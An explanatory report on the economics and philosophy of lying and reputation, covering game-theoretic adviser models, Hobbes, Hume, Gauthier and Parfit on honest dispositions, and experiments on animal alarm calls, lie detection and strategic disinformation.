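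Mathevet and colleagues computed how an opportunist would manage such a reputation. When his reputation is very high, he praises every bad project and clients still believe him. At lower levels he mixes lies with honest warnings, and with rare exceptions he lies more often as his reputation improves. They suggest Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as cases of firms relaxing their standards when they were most popular, but call this evidence anecdotal.

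Mathevet and colleagues show that, for any fixed level of patience, an opportunist who imitates a rule too close to the ideal rate of 3/7 (about 43%) does no better than he would with no reputation to build, unless clients are already almost certain that he follows the rule.

The adviser example suggests that this is because clients get very little evidence that he is following a rule when his behavior is close to what they would tolerate from an opportunist anyway. If the rule has him praise 20% of bad projects, clients will follow an opportunist who praises everything as long as they are at least 71% sure that he follows the rule. Starting from 50%, he could reach that level with two warnings. If the rule has him praise 42% of bad projects, clients must be at least 98.5% sure. As long as they are following his praise, each warning can multiply their confidence by at most 1.015, so he would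 need at least 46 warnings from the same starting point.

### Letting clients check the dice

An adviser could also earn more than 0.3 by giving clients a way to verify his lying rate. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin had noted that the loss disappears if others can inspect a player's randomizing device afterwards. In a 2017 draft of *Persuasion for the long run*, James Best and Daniel Quigley turn this into a procedure for a seller who wants to lie about half of his low-quality goods. He shakes a coin in a cup, puts the cup on the table and looks at the coin without showing it to the customer. Then he learns the quality of the goods and makes his claim. After deciding whether to buy, the customer lifts the cup and records how the coin landed.

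The adviser could do the same with seven numbered balls. Before looking at a project, he draws a ball and hides it. He praises a bad project if the number is 1, 2 or 3 and condemns it otherwise. The client can't tell whether his praise is true when she hears it, but later clients can see whether he followed the rule. They go on listening if he praised a bad project after drawing a 2, but stop if he had drawn a 5. They never have to punish him for a permitted lie, so he keeps the full 0.6.

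He also needs less patience to follow this rule than to be completely honest. If clients ignore him forever after a breach, he loses 0.6 per round, compared with 0.3 under complete honesty, so he follows the rule when δ is at least 0.625, rather than 0.77.

Pei objects that the device still requires commitment, because an adviser who has broken the rule would not want to reveal which ball he drew. The objection is decisive if the adviser reports the draw himself. It is weaker if the client lifts the cup, but then someone has to prevent the adviser from swapping the ball. The device also doesn't remove the loss from inaccurate reviews, since clients may still punish the adviser for praising a project that was good.

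### Why a vaguer record can help

For that case, Best and Quigley propose instead that a platform collect the reviews and show clients only whether the adviser's current rating is good or bad. The platform might check his record after every 1,000 projects and renew his good rating if no more than 290 of the projects he praised were bad. Otherwise, his rating is bad for a fixed period, during which clients ignore him.

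The adviser will praise about 300 good projects and can also praise 290 bad ones, so his influence is about 0.59. At some points he will have enough lies left to praise whatever he sees. A client who knew this would ignore him, but she can't see how many lies he has left or when the next check is due. She knows only that about 51% of his praise is true on average, which is enough for her to follow it. Over a long enough period, errors in individual reviews largely cancel out, so an adviser who stays within the limit rarely loses his rating by accident.

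The final version of *Persuasion for the long run* (2024) proves more generally that coarse summary statistics can support any equilibrium that the sender prefers to a single exchange, without wasteful punishment. In the adviser example, the adviser gets nearly all of the gain. His clients earn about 0.01 each, though they would earn 0.3 if the platform set its limit low enough to require near-complete honesty.

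Best and Quigley compare their model with a rule that the US securities industry's self-regulatory body introduced in 2002. The rule required brokerages to publish what share of their recommendations fell into each category, such as "buy". The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42%, and share prices began to respond more strongly to them. One would expect both changes if brokers had become less free with praise and clients had therefore discounted it less, although a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes.

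## Is it better to be honest by disposition or to lie only when it pays?

An opportunistic adviser decides for each bad project whether he would gain more than he would lose by lying. Philosophers have long asked whether a self-interested person would do better to skip this calculation and keep his word even when breaking it would benefit him.

Thomas Hobbes described both kinds of person in the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) on keeping agreements (*Of Other Laws of Nature*, Standard Ebooks). A just man takes care that all his actions are just, and a few lapses don't change what he is. An unjust man may behave equally well out of fear, but he remains unjust because he acts on "the apparent benefit of what he is to do". The two would act differently if they had nothing to fear.

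### The Foole and the knave

Hobbes argues that people must keep their covenants, then presents the opposite case through a character he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that breaking a covenant is what people mean by injustice. But he asks whether breaking one can be unreasonable when the breaker gains by it, especially if he gains something, such as a kingdom, that makes him too powerful to punish.

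Hobbes's reply concerns a person whose partner has already performed, or whom some authority can compel, so he doesn't ask anyone to go first without security. Without such an authority, nobody can survive alone, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks his covenant "declareth that he thinks he may with reason do so", and no group that understood its own interest would accept him. He can get in only "by the error of them that receive him", which he cannot reasonably rely on, so if he prospers, he was lucky rather than wise. A usurper also cannot reasonably expect to win a kingdom, and if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

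This is a good argument against breaking a covenant in public. By the honesty condition, the loss Hobbes describes is so large that even a modest chance of discovery should deter a patient man. But a man who cheats in secret declares nothing, and if the chance of discovery is one in a thousand, he isn't relying on luck. In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf (2009) compares the Foole with the Lydian shepherd of Plato's *Republic*, whose ring makes him invisible, and poses a new challenge by giving the Foole a similar advantage.

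A century after Hobbes, David Hume described a more careful version of the Foole in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" is a selective liar. He agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but he sees that a particular betrayal may add a good deal to his fortune without much harm to society, so he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

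Hume admits that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be "a little difficult to find any" that convinces him. Most people feel an aversion to treachery that no profit outweighs, and they value peace of mind and a clear conscience. In this report's terms, they have a high lying cost. The knave has no lying cost, and Hume doesn't claim that an argument could give him one.

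Hume also doubts that knaves are as capable as they think. He says they intend to cheat "with moderation and secrecy", but give in to a great temptation and lose their reputation and all future trust. This prediction about how real knaves behave leaves open whether a knave with perfect self-control would do better than an honest man.

### Offers that the knave does not get

Hobbes's allies judge a man by what he has done. In *Morals by agreement*, David Gauthier (1986) supposes that people can also partly see what someone is disposed to do before they make a deal with him. Gauthier answers the Foole by comparing two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* always does whatever is best for himself. A *constrained maximizer* does his part in a fair arrangement that benefits everyone, even when he could gain more by cheating. He loses those gains, but people offer him deals they would not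 offer a straightforward maximizer.

A small example shows when this is worthwhile. An honest agent whom others trust earns 1 from a joint venture. An opportunist whom they take for honest cheats them and earns 1 + g. If they spot him, they leave him out and he earns 0. With a chance s that they spot him, he earns (1 − s)(1 + g) on average, so honesty does better when

s > g/(1 + g)

If g = 0.5, partners have to spot him more than one third of the time. The threshold is 9% when g = 0.1, 50% when g = 1 and 90% when g = 9, so when the temptation is large, they have to be very good judges of character.

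They may also turn away honest agents by mistake. Honesty then pays only if an honest agent's chance of winning their trust is more than 1 + g times an opportunist's. If they reject one honest agent in ten and g is still 0.5, they must spot more than 40% of opportunists for honesty to pay.

Gauthier adds that constrained maximizers must make up a significant proportion of the population, because honest agents sometimes trust opportunists. Suppose agents meet at random, honest agents always recognize each other, and an honest agent who trusts an opportunist loses 0.5. Two opportunists who meet earn nothing. With g = 0.5, if honest agents spot half of the opportunists, they do better than opportunists only when they make up more than half of the population. If they spot 80%, the threshold falls to one eighth. If they spot only a third, they do worse whatever their share of the population.

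Gauthier claims that a population of constrained maximizers would be stable. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the model to allow for accidental exploitation but still finds the argument defective. He suggests it works only for one agent entering a population that follows simple rules, and not when everyone is choosing a strategy. This could matter when almost everyone is honest and judging character takes effort, because people then have little reason to keep doing it. They spot fewer opportunists, and opportunism becomes advantageous.

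### Why it can pay to blush

The economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions make dispositions visible. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) observes that a blush may give away a lie, but that being known as a blusher is a great advantage where people need to trust each other. In his later book, which Collins (2012) summarizes in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank treats emotions as commitment devices. Guilt stops a person from cheating even when he calmly calculates that he would gain from it, and anger drives him to punish a cheat even when he loses by doing so.

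Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* repeats one of Frank's examples, in which two friends consider opening a restaurant, one as cook and the other as bookkeeper. The cook could overstate what the food cost and the bookkeeper could falsify the books, so the venture is risky unless each believes the other would feel too guilty to cheat. The same article describes Thomas Schelling's solution for a kidnap victim who wants to promise her kidnapper that she won't testify if he lets her go. She could confess to him a terrible crime of her own, so that each could ruin the other. Few victims have such a crime to confess, but most people have a conscience that can help make their promises believable.

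A conscience raises its owner's income only if other people can tell that he has one. If nobody could detect it, it would only deprive him of the gains from cheating. Frank's argument therefore depends on emotional signals that are hard to fake.

*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory depends on Gauthier's constrained maximization, which it regards as discredited. If guilt makes someone prefer to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, his payoffs have changed and he is no longer playing that game. The article still finds a role for emotions in games like the stag hunt. Its objection to Frank affects how we should describe an honest person more than it affects his prospects. Whether he is constraining his self-interest or simply dislikes cheating, others will offer to cooperate with him only if they can tell him from a cheat.

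### How well can people judge character?

People can predict to some extent whether a partner will cooperate. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined six studies in which students talked face to face for 10 to 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. Before learning the outcome, they predicted each other's choices. The odds that a student predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who cooperated as for those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). One of the six studies found no accuracy.

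That is probably too little for Gauthier's argument to succeed among strangers. If people who judged this well trusted 80% of honest agents, they would also trust about 65% of opportunists. Honest agents would be only 1.24 times as likely to be trusted, so honesty would pay only if cheating added less than 24% to an agent's earnings. The temptation was much larger in the first of the six studies, where each player earned $1 if both defected and $2 if both cooperated, while a player who defected on a cooperator earned $3. Cheating therefore doubled what a player gained from being trusted. At the combined accuracy, honesty would pay in that game only if people trusted fewer than about 16% of honest agents.

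*Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) reports even less accuracy. In the study, 105 students chatted in groups of three for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow. Their predictions of who would defect were no better than chance. Four gestures that earlier research had linked to untrustworthiness, such as crossing the arms and touching the face, did not predict defection either. People may judge better when they know that a deal is coming and can question each other about it.

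Longer acquaintance might also help, but these studies contain little evidence of it. Among the few students who already knew each other, predictions were perfect in one study that Sparks and colleagues analyzed and no better than chance in another. These studies of people don't settle whether anyone can read an AI system's dispositions.

### Why not just seem honest?

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised an objection to Gauthier. If trustworthy people get better offers, people would do better still to appear trustworthy and break promises whenever that benefits them. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reports Gauthier's reply that people are too "translucent" to always hide their real intentions while negotiating. However, the experiments suggest that strangers can often hide their intentions.

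Manson and colleagues describe an evolutionary form of the same problem. If cooperators attract each other with a signal that is hard for defectors to imitate, any mutation that lets defectors produce it easily will spread. They mention a more stable possibility, in which deceivers and skeptical receivers keep adapting to each other. People could then end up usually cooperating and occasionally exploiting one another.

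To keep up the appearance, a pretender has to remember what he told whom, keep his story consistent with facts that may come out later, and show feelings he doesn't have. If this effort lowers his payoff by k per venture, honesty does better when s > (g − k)/(1 + g). With g = 0.5, a k of 0.2 lowers the threshold from 33% to 20%, and at a k of 0.5 honesty does at least as well even if nobody ever spots a pretender.

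An opportunist may also have to pretend all the time to profit only now and then. If he can gain 0.5 by cheating in one venture out of ten, his average gain is 0.05 per venture, and pretending isn't worth it if the effort outweighs that gain. But Hume's knave can pretend with little effort because he really is honest in the other nine ventures, so he has few lies to remember and nothing in his past to conceal. The effort of pretending is therefore greatest for people who cheat often. It does little to stop someone who, like Sobel's enemy, behaves well for years while he waits for one large prize.

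### When the time comes to keep the promise

Parfit mainly objects to a different step in Gauthier's argument, the claim that if it is in a person's interest to have a disposition, it is rational for him to act on it, even when the act makes him worse off.

Parfit replies with a story about two people on a desert island. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The other turns himself into someone who ignores threats, and since each can see the other's dispositions, he expects the threats to stop. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Although it was sensible for the second man to become someone who ignores threats, it would be absurd for him to ignore this one and die for a coconut.

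Gauthier came to accept that nobody need stick to a disposition that has turned out to be a mistake. Parfit argues that Gauthier should also require that the disposition benefit its owner at the time he acts on it. Being trustworthy helps a person while he is negotiating an agreement. When he has to keep the agreement, being trustworthy helps him only if he is negotiating another one at the same time, or if his partners would find out that he had broken it. If he could break his promise quickly and secretly, he would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

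Parfit agrees with Gauthier that a self-interested person should become trustworthy if that is how to get the best offers, but they disagree about whether it is rational to keep each promise afterwards. Their disagreement would not matter to a client who knew that her adviser was unable to change. If he can change, then even if she reads his character perfectly when they sign the contract, she learns only that he means what he says that day.

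### Can an agent trust its own estimate of the risk?

There is also a practical case for lying occasionally. On this view, a person should judge speech, like any other action, by its consequences, including lost credibility, angry victims and damage to customs of trust that other people rely on. Even honest people make mistakes, so listeners look for someone reliable enough. An unusually well-informed person could tell some lies and still mislead people less often than most honest speakers do. Many everyday lies, such as "I like your hat", are impossible to check. Telling the truth can also harm the speaker, as when robbers ask a traveler whether he has handed over all his money.

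The arithmetic of selective lying supports much of this. The adviser who praised one bad project in five kept his client's trust and had more influence than an honest one. But he knew exactly how much lying she would tolerate. A real liar has to estimate the risk when he would like it to be small. The gain is immediate, while the loss is uncertain and may come much later. He also gets poor feedback, because people who stop believing him often don't say so.

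Such a bias can lead an adviser to tell lies that lose him more than he gains. Suppose his discount factor is 0.95 and his client catches half of his lies. Under the honesty condition, he should refuse any lie worth up to 2.85 ordinary decisions. If he believes she catches only a quarter of them, he will tell any lie worth more than about 1.43. When he tells a lie worth 1.5, he loses 2.85 on average, nearly twice what he gains.

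Even unbiased errors can make it better never to lie. Suppose an agent is tempted to lie on 100 occasions. Counting all consequences, a lie would gain him 1 on each of 20 occasions and lose him 4 on each of the other 80. If he judges 90% of each kind correctly, he tells 18 lies that benefit him and 8 that harm him, and ends up 14 worse off than if he had always told the truth. He would need to be right more than 94% of the time to gain by lying. This argument for an honest disposition is stronger than Gauthier's in one respect, because it works even if nobody can read the agent's character.

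An honest disposition doesn't require honesty in every case. A person can decide on exceptions in advance, when he has nothing to gain from them, and choose only those he would be willing to announce. A client has no reason to distrust an adviser who says he would lie to a robber. The argument for an honest disposition also depends on the odds. If a person has 100 chances to lie, half of which would gain him 1 and half of which would lose him 1, and he judges each type with 90% accuracy, lying selectively leaves him 40 better off than never lying. The better an agent is at judging when a lie is safe, the weaker this argument becomes.

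## Do liars lose influence in practice?

Liars lose influence when receivers find out that a statement was false, connect it with the speaker and believe him less afterwards. Some animals and people do all three. But researchers have also found liars who kept their audience, and in one series of experiments a liar took followers from an honest rival.

### Alarm calls that stop working

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for different predators. A leopard call sends other vervets up trees, while an eagle call makes them look up or run into bushes. *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) describes an experiment the two had published in 1988. They repeatedly played one monkey's recorded leopard call to another when no leopard was nearby, and the listener soon stopped responding. They then played the same caller's eagle call, and the listener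 responded as strongly as if there had been an eagle.

Among vervet monkeys, distrust of a caller carried over between calls with the same meaning. Vervets have two different-sounding calls, a "wrr" and a "chutter", for the approach of a rival group. A monkey that had learned to ignore one caller's wrr also ignored that caller's chutter. According to the Open University's *Vocal communication*, the group responds again at once if researchers switch to a different monkey's call.

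A vervet that raised false alarms would therefore lose credibility on one subject and keep it on others. The experiment is an imperfect test of lying, because the unreliable caller was a loudspeaker and no monkey gained anything from the false alarms. Cheney and Seyfarth also doubt that monkeys think about what other monkeys believe. If they are right, a receiver can learn to ignore a liar without understanding its motives, as long as she notices that no leopard comes.

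The same kind of learning may make cheap talk useful to baboons. Cheney and Seyfarth played lower-ranking females the scream of a dominant female that had recently threatened them. In 15 pairs, the lower-ranking female reacted for less time if the dominant female had grunted to her after the threat. Lower-ranking females may simply have learned that attacks seldom follow grunts. If so, a female that often attacked after grunting should lose the ability to calm others, but Cheney and Seyfarth did not test this.

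Fork-tailed drongos, birds of the Kalahari Desert, show how a deceiver can get around such learning. They follow other animals, including pied babblers and meerkats, and give true alarm calls when they see a predator, which lets the other animals spend less time watching for danger and more time feeding. But when one of these animals finds a large piece of food, a drongo may give a false alarm and steal the food the animal leaves behind. Stolen food makes up 23% of what drongos eat by weight, according to *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014).

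Each drongo has 9 to 32 alarm calls, many of which imitate other species. To find out what this variety is for, Flower and colleagues gave food to 22 wild babblers and played them alarm calls in sets of three, 20 minutes apart. The babblers went back to feeding sooner after the third call if all three were the same, but stayed away as long as before if the third was of a different type.

Wild drongos take advantage of this. Flower and colleagues watched 42 drongos make 151 repeat attempts on targets they had already tried to rob, and the birds changed their call about 74% of the time. They changed it more often after a failed attempt, and after a failure they were more likely to succeed with a new call than with the old one. Both differences were barely statistically significant (p = 0.039 and p = 0.045).

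A drongo that kept using the same false call would lose its influence, as the theory predicts. Drongos avoid this by switching calls, which works because babblers seem to learn to distrust particular calls rather than particular birds. Flower and colleagues suggest that a species able to recognize individuals could track a caller's reputation across all its calls. They also think babblers might eventually learn to ignore every call a drongo can make.

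Babblers may put up with many false alarms anyway, because ignoring a true one is so dangerous. Suppose that a babbler loses one meal by fleeing, and that staying when there is a hawk is as bad as losing 50 meals. It should then flee if the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being true, even if 48 alarms in 49 are false. The client in the adviser example stops listening when more than half of the praise she hears is false. A liar can therefore lie far more often to a receiver who would suffer badly by ignoring the truth.

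### Lies, broken promises and bluffs

A profitable lie usually harms the listener, so it is hard to know whether she stops trusting the liar because he lied or because she lost money. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, separated these two causes. In each round of their game, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If she passed it, it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The experimenters controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round.

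Before each of the first two rounds, the partner also sent half of the participants a message saying he would return a substantial amount. He therefore treated everyone equally badly but lied to only half of them. After the second round, he sent some participants an apology, a promise to behave better, or both.

Participants who had received no false messages came to trust the partner again after he consistently returned the money. Those he had lied to never fully recovered their trust, even if he apologized, promised to change and then behaved just as well. A promise to change made trust return faster, but it helped less if he had lied.

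Passing the money pays only if the participant thinks the chance of getting $9 back, instead of nothing, is more than two-thirds. Everyone saw the same returns, so the people who had received false messages must have thought worse of the partner than the others did. Schweitzer and colleagues had expected this, because a lie makes it clear that the partner meant to take the money. Without the lie, a participant could still suppose that the partner had been careless or had misunderstood the game.

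The experiment made it easy to catch the partner lying and to trust him again later. Participants found out about each lie within the round, and they saw what he would have returned even when they kept their money. Outside a laboratory, a client who stops funding an adviser's projects may never find out that he has become honest, so an adviser caught lying may find it harder to regain trust than the partner did. But the client may also take much longer to catch him.

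Schweitzer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004), in which people watched an interview with a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. She won more trust by apologizing than by denying the accusation if it was of incompetence, but denial worked better if it was of dishonesty. An apology for a lie confirms that the speaker is someone who lies, while a denial leaves room for doubt. People caught lying may therefore have a reason to lie again.

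The claim that states lose influence by bluffing rests more on theory. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori, 2002) models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that meet repeatedly in different situations. In the model, a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and is less likely to achieve its goals in the near future. A state may therefore do better to admit that it won't fight over a minor issue, so that others will believe its threats over a major one. Sartori concludes that threats can be credible even without "domestic audience costs", the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down in public.

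This is the honesty condition applied to states, and it follows from the model's assumptions rather than from data on states that bluffed. Historical evidence would be hard to interpret because when a state threatens war and then backs down, others learn both that its threat was false and that it was unwilling to fight. If they challenge it again, they may doubt its resolve more than its honesty.

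### How well people detect lies, and how often they tell them

The honesty condition depends on how likely a lie is to be discovered. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, cite work by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) showing that people do little better than chance at recognizing lies when they hear them. People rely too much on facial expressions and pauses, which are weak clues.

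A client therefore learns almost nothing by watching her adviser's face. If she catches him lying, it will usually be because the facts come out later or his claim was implausible. He therefore risks much more by praising a project that will visibly fail within a year than by telling her that a project she turned down would have succeeded.

Oey and colleagues studied how people use plausibility to tell and detect lies in a game where a sender saw the facts and reported on them to a receiver, who could accept the report or call it a lie. The sender gained more from bigger lies if the receiver accepted them, and the receiver was penalized for false accusations. Senders made their lies more or less extreme depending on what was likely to be true, and receivers considered the sender's goals when deciding what to challenge. In a second experiment, senders fitted their lies to what the receiver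 believed, even when they knew the receiver was wrong. Skeptical receivers can therefore limit the size of lies even if they can't catch the ones that remain.

Many people also pass up lies that would benefit them. *Signaling motives in lying games* (Fries, 2024) describes an experiment by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) that many researchers have since adapted. Participants roll a die in private and report the number. They receive that many Swiss francs, except that a six pays nothing. Reporting a five earns 5 francs, while honest reports earn 2.5 on average. The experimenters can't tell whether a particular person has lied, but they can compare all the reports with what honest rolls would produce. The results suggest that some participants tell the truth and others lie. Some of the liars report a four, although a five would pay them more.

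In a 2019 meta-study of such experiments, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond concluded that people care about how honest they look. Reporting a four arouses less suspicion than reporting a five because it pays less. They also found that people were less likely to falsely claim a high-paying outcome when it was rare. Oey and colleagues cite research, including a 2005 paper by Uri Gneezy, in which people lied more when the lie might benefit the listener. People also lied less when others could check the facts.

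This dislike of lying makes many speakers worth listening to even in a single exchange, as models in which speakers are averse to lying predict. It also protects people who don't share it. A habitual liar who keeps moving to new clients can continue to be believed if enough advisers are honest for clients to trust praise, and if clients can't recognize a liar when they meet one.

Observers become suspicious of people who report what pays best. Fries cites an experiment by Bašić and Quercia (2022) in which observers said they would be less willing to employ or lend money to someone who had reported a high-paying die roll. This suspicion also hurts honest people who did roll a high-paying number.

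The harm a suspected lie does to a reputation depends on who else would have told it. In Fries's example, students tell a professor they are too ill to take an exam. Some are ill, some have another emergency that the university doesn't accept as an excuse, and some just want to avoid the exam. If emergencies become more common, more of the messages are false. But in Fries's model the professor thinks better of the senders, because a smaller share of the liars are shirking. A liar can therefore keep much of his reputation if his audience thinks a decent person might have told the same lie.

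### How a liar can beat an honest rival

A speaker whom nobody follows has no client to lose, unlike the adviser in the original example. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) studies two advisers who compete for one client. In each round, both advisers see the same imperfect evidence about whether a draw will be black or white, and each states how likely each color is. The client hears both but bets on the color that her chosen adviser calls more likely. After the draw, she chooses whom to follow in the next round. The advisers care only about how often she picks them.

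Kurvers and colleagues assume that she gives each adviser a weight, so that the two weights add up to 1, and follows the adviser with the larger one. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights, and let c₁ and c₂ be the probabilities that the advisers gave to the color that won. The first adviser's new weight is

w₁c₁² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²)

This rule rewards an adviser for being confident and right, and penalizes him for being confident and wrong. If both advisers say the same thing, their weights don't change.

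Suppose the chosen adviser has a weight of 0.8 and the ignored one 0.2. The evidence gives black a 40% chance, and the chosen adviser honestly reports this. The ignored adviser can agree or can contradict the evidence:

| Chance of black that the ignored adviser states | His weight if black wins (40% chance) | His weight if white wins (60% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (the truth) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
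| 90% (a lie) | 0.56 | 0.01 |

The adviser has a 40% chance of taking over if he lies, whereas if he tells the truth, the person he advises goes on ignoring him whatever happens. An adviser who would be ignored if he were honest has no future influence to lose, so even a small chance of gaining some is a reason to lie.

He does lose something if the lie fails, since a weight of 0.01 makes it harder to regain influence later. So when there are more rounds to play, his best strategy against an honest rival is more cautious. He contradicts the evidence when it is weak and his own weight is low, but stays closer to the truth when the evidence is strong. If his weight is nearly as large as his rival's, he exaggerates only a little. Once she chooses him, he tells the truth. He and his rival then say the same thing, so the weights stop changing and she keeps choosing him.

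Kurvers and colleagues ran a pilot study with 28 people and six preregistered experiments with 802 to test whether real people would follow such an adviser. Participants played 20 rounds as the client, with two cartoon advisers controlled by a computer program. In each round, both advisers saw the same 75 balls from a rack of 100 black and white balls, and then the program drew one ball from the whole rack.

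The honest adviser always named the color it had seen more of, and was more confident when the majority was larger. The strategic adviser did the same when the participant had chosen it. When the participant ignored it, it told the truth only if more than 75% of the balls it saw were one color. Otherwise, it named the color it had seen less of, with medium confidence.

In five of the 20 rounds, 90 of the balls were the same color. The other 15 rounds had 50, 60, 70 or 80 balls of one color, depending on the version of the experiment. The table gives the results for the version with 50, which had the weakest evidence. The slope is the change per round in the log-odds that participants chose the strategic adviser, starting from even odds in the first round. The last column gives the probability each slope implies for a typical participant, group or pair in round 20.

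| Study | Who chose the adviser | Slope (95% interval) | Implied probability of choosing the strategic adviser in round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 28 individuals | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) | 68% |
| 1 | 40 individuals, paid for wins | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.14) | 87% |
| 2 | 35 individuals, paid a flat fee | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) | 68% |
| 3 | 45 individuals, paid for wins | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 55% |
| 4 | 60 individuals in a laboratory | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.11) | 85% |
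| 4 | 30 groups of five, by majority vote | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | 76% |
| 5 | 50 individuals online | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.13) | 87% |
| 5 | 25 groups online, by majority vote | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.14) | 87% |
| 6 | 50 pairs who discussed each choice | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) | 72% |

The strategic adviser gained followers in every study except the third, where the effect was not statistically significant. The third study repeated the weakest-evidence version of the first, yet the intervals for the two don't overlap. The effect therefore seems reliable in direction but not in size. Neither voting nor discussion protected people from the effect.

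The effect was generally smaller when the evidence was stronger. In the first experiment, the slopes for 60, 70 and 80 balls were 0.03, 0.06 and 0.03. In the second they were 0.03, 0.00 and −0.01.

Participants were most likely to change advisers when they had lost and the ignored adviser had named the winning color. They seem to have noticed that they would have won by following him, but not considered how often he would have been wrong.

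At the weakest level of evidence, the lying adviser was wrong no more often than the honest one. The rack held 50 balls of each color, so any forecast had an even chance of being right, including one that contradicted a slight majority in the sample. Participants also lost nothing by choosing the liar, because he told the truth whenever they chose him. The experiments show that a liar can gain influence without being more accurate, but in this version his lies also gave clients no evidence to use against him.

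With stronger evidence, a careful client could catch him, though it might take a long time. Suppose she knows that one adviser reports the majority color and the other contradicts it, but not which is which. If 60 balls in 100 are the same color, she needs an average of 40 disagreements to be at least 95% sure who the liar is. She needs 10 if 70 are the same color, and 5 if 80 are. Disagreements also occur only while she is following the honest adviser. Once she switches to the liar, he starts telling the truth, so she gets no more evidence against him.

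Kurvers and colleagues don't claim that real advisers often use this strategy. In earlier experiments with people as advisers, those the client ignored mostly exaggerated their confidence rather than contradicting the evidence, and they became more accurate when she chose them. They may have disliked lying outright, or worried about their reputations outside the experiment. Kurvers and colleagues suspect that advice would move further from the truth if more than two advisers competed.

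### Reputation without facts to check

The client in those experiments at least saw the result of every bet. *Manipulative communication in humans and machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, describes computer simulations of agents that talk only about their own and each other's honesty. Each agent checks what it hears against what it already believes and sometimes notices signs that a speaker is lying. If a message seems false, the agent ignores it and trusts the speaker less.

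One agent in the simulations always lied, yet it could still gain an excellent reputation. Flattery worked reliably, especially on other dishonest agents, because they lied often and praised their flatterer to everyone else when they did. Boasting to highly respected agents was riskier but often worked even better, since others believed those agents when they repeated the boast. In many runs, the liar heard so much praise that it became convinced of its own honesty, even though it had registered each lie.

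Honest agents sometimes did badly. If the group held a false opinion, an agent that told the truth seemed to be lying, and the others trusted it less. Checking whether a claim is plausible protects an agent from lies only if most of what it already believes is true. These agents talked only about one another's honesty, so no outside event, such as a failed project or a leopard that never appeared, could correct a shared mistake. The simulations therefore show how reputations can go wrong when people judge speakers only by what others say about them, but not how often this happens.

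Receivers may also know that someone lied to them but be unable to hold it against the liar. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) models senders and receivers who meet at random and have no individual reputations. The sender sees a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies, and the receiver either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins if she gets the result right, and otherwise the sender wins. Players then sometimes copy others in the same role who did better, and are more likely to do so when the difference in payoffs is large.

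If the population is infinitely large, the model cycles endlessly. Lying spreads while most receivers believe, and disbelief spreads while most senders lie. Truth-telling then spreads because true messages mislead receivers who disbelieve them, and belief returns. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one strategy in each role. The role with less at stake tends to win, and almost always does when populations are large. For example, if receivers have more at stake than senders, they copy successful strategies faster and are likely to settle on a single strategy first. Senders can then adopt whichever strategy exploits it.

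In about half of the cases where senders win in this model, everyone tells the truth and nobody believes it. This resembles the adviser who calls every good project bad, except that here the receivers have learned the wrong code. The result also depends on players only copying one another. If all the receivers believed and all the senders lied, a single receiver who tried disbelief would do better, and others would copy her. But as long as reputations are collective, an individual liar keeps everything he gains and shares the resulting distrust with every other sender.

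### When an audience rewards sincerity

Some audiences may regard a speaker as honest even when they see that his claims are false. *When liars are considered honest*, by Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues, uses Donald Trump as its main example. Fact-checkers counted more than 30,000 false or misleading claims by him during his first term as US president. In an April 2018 poll, 75% of Republicans considered him honest, while the vast majority of Democrats did not.

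Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that people use two standards of honesty. In fact-speaking, a speaker tries to describe the world accurately. In belief-speaking, he expresses what he sincerely feels and believes. A listener who cares about sincerity may consider a speaker honest even when he is wrong.

By this report's definition of lying, that listener has a point, because a person who believes a false claim is not lying when he makes it, so a count of false claims is not a count of lies. But sincerity doesn't make a speaker reliable. If a client's adviser sincerely believed every project was good, his praise would be as uninformative as a habitual liar's.

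Lewandowsky and colleagues analyzed four million tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2011 and 2022. They scored each tweet for "belief-speaking", its similarity in meaning to words such as "feel" and "guess", and for "fact-speaking", its similarity to words such as "evidence" and "analyze". They then compared these scores with the trustworthiness ratings that NewsGuard, an independent service, gave the news sites the tweets linked to. Among Republicans, a 10% increase in belief-speaking went with a 12.8-point drop in the site's rating, on a 100-point scale. Among Democrats, there was no such relationship. In both parties, tweets with more fact-speaking linked to higher-rated sites.

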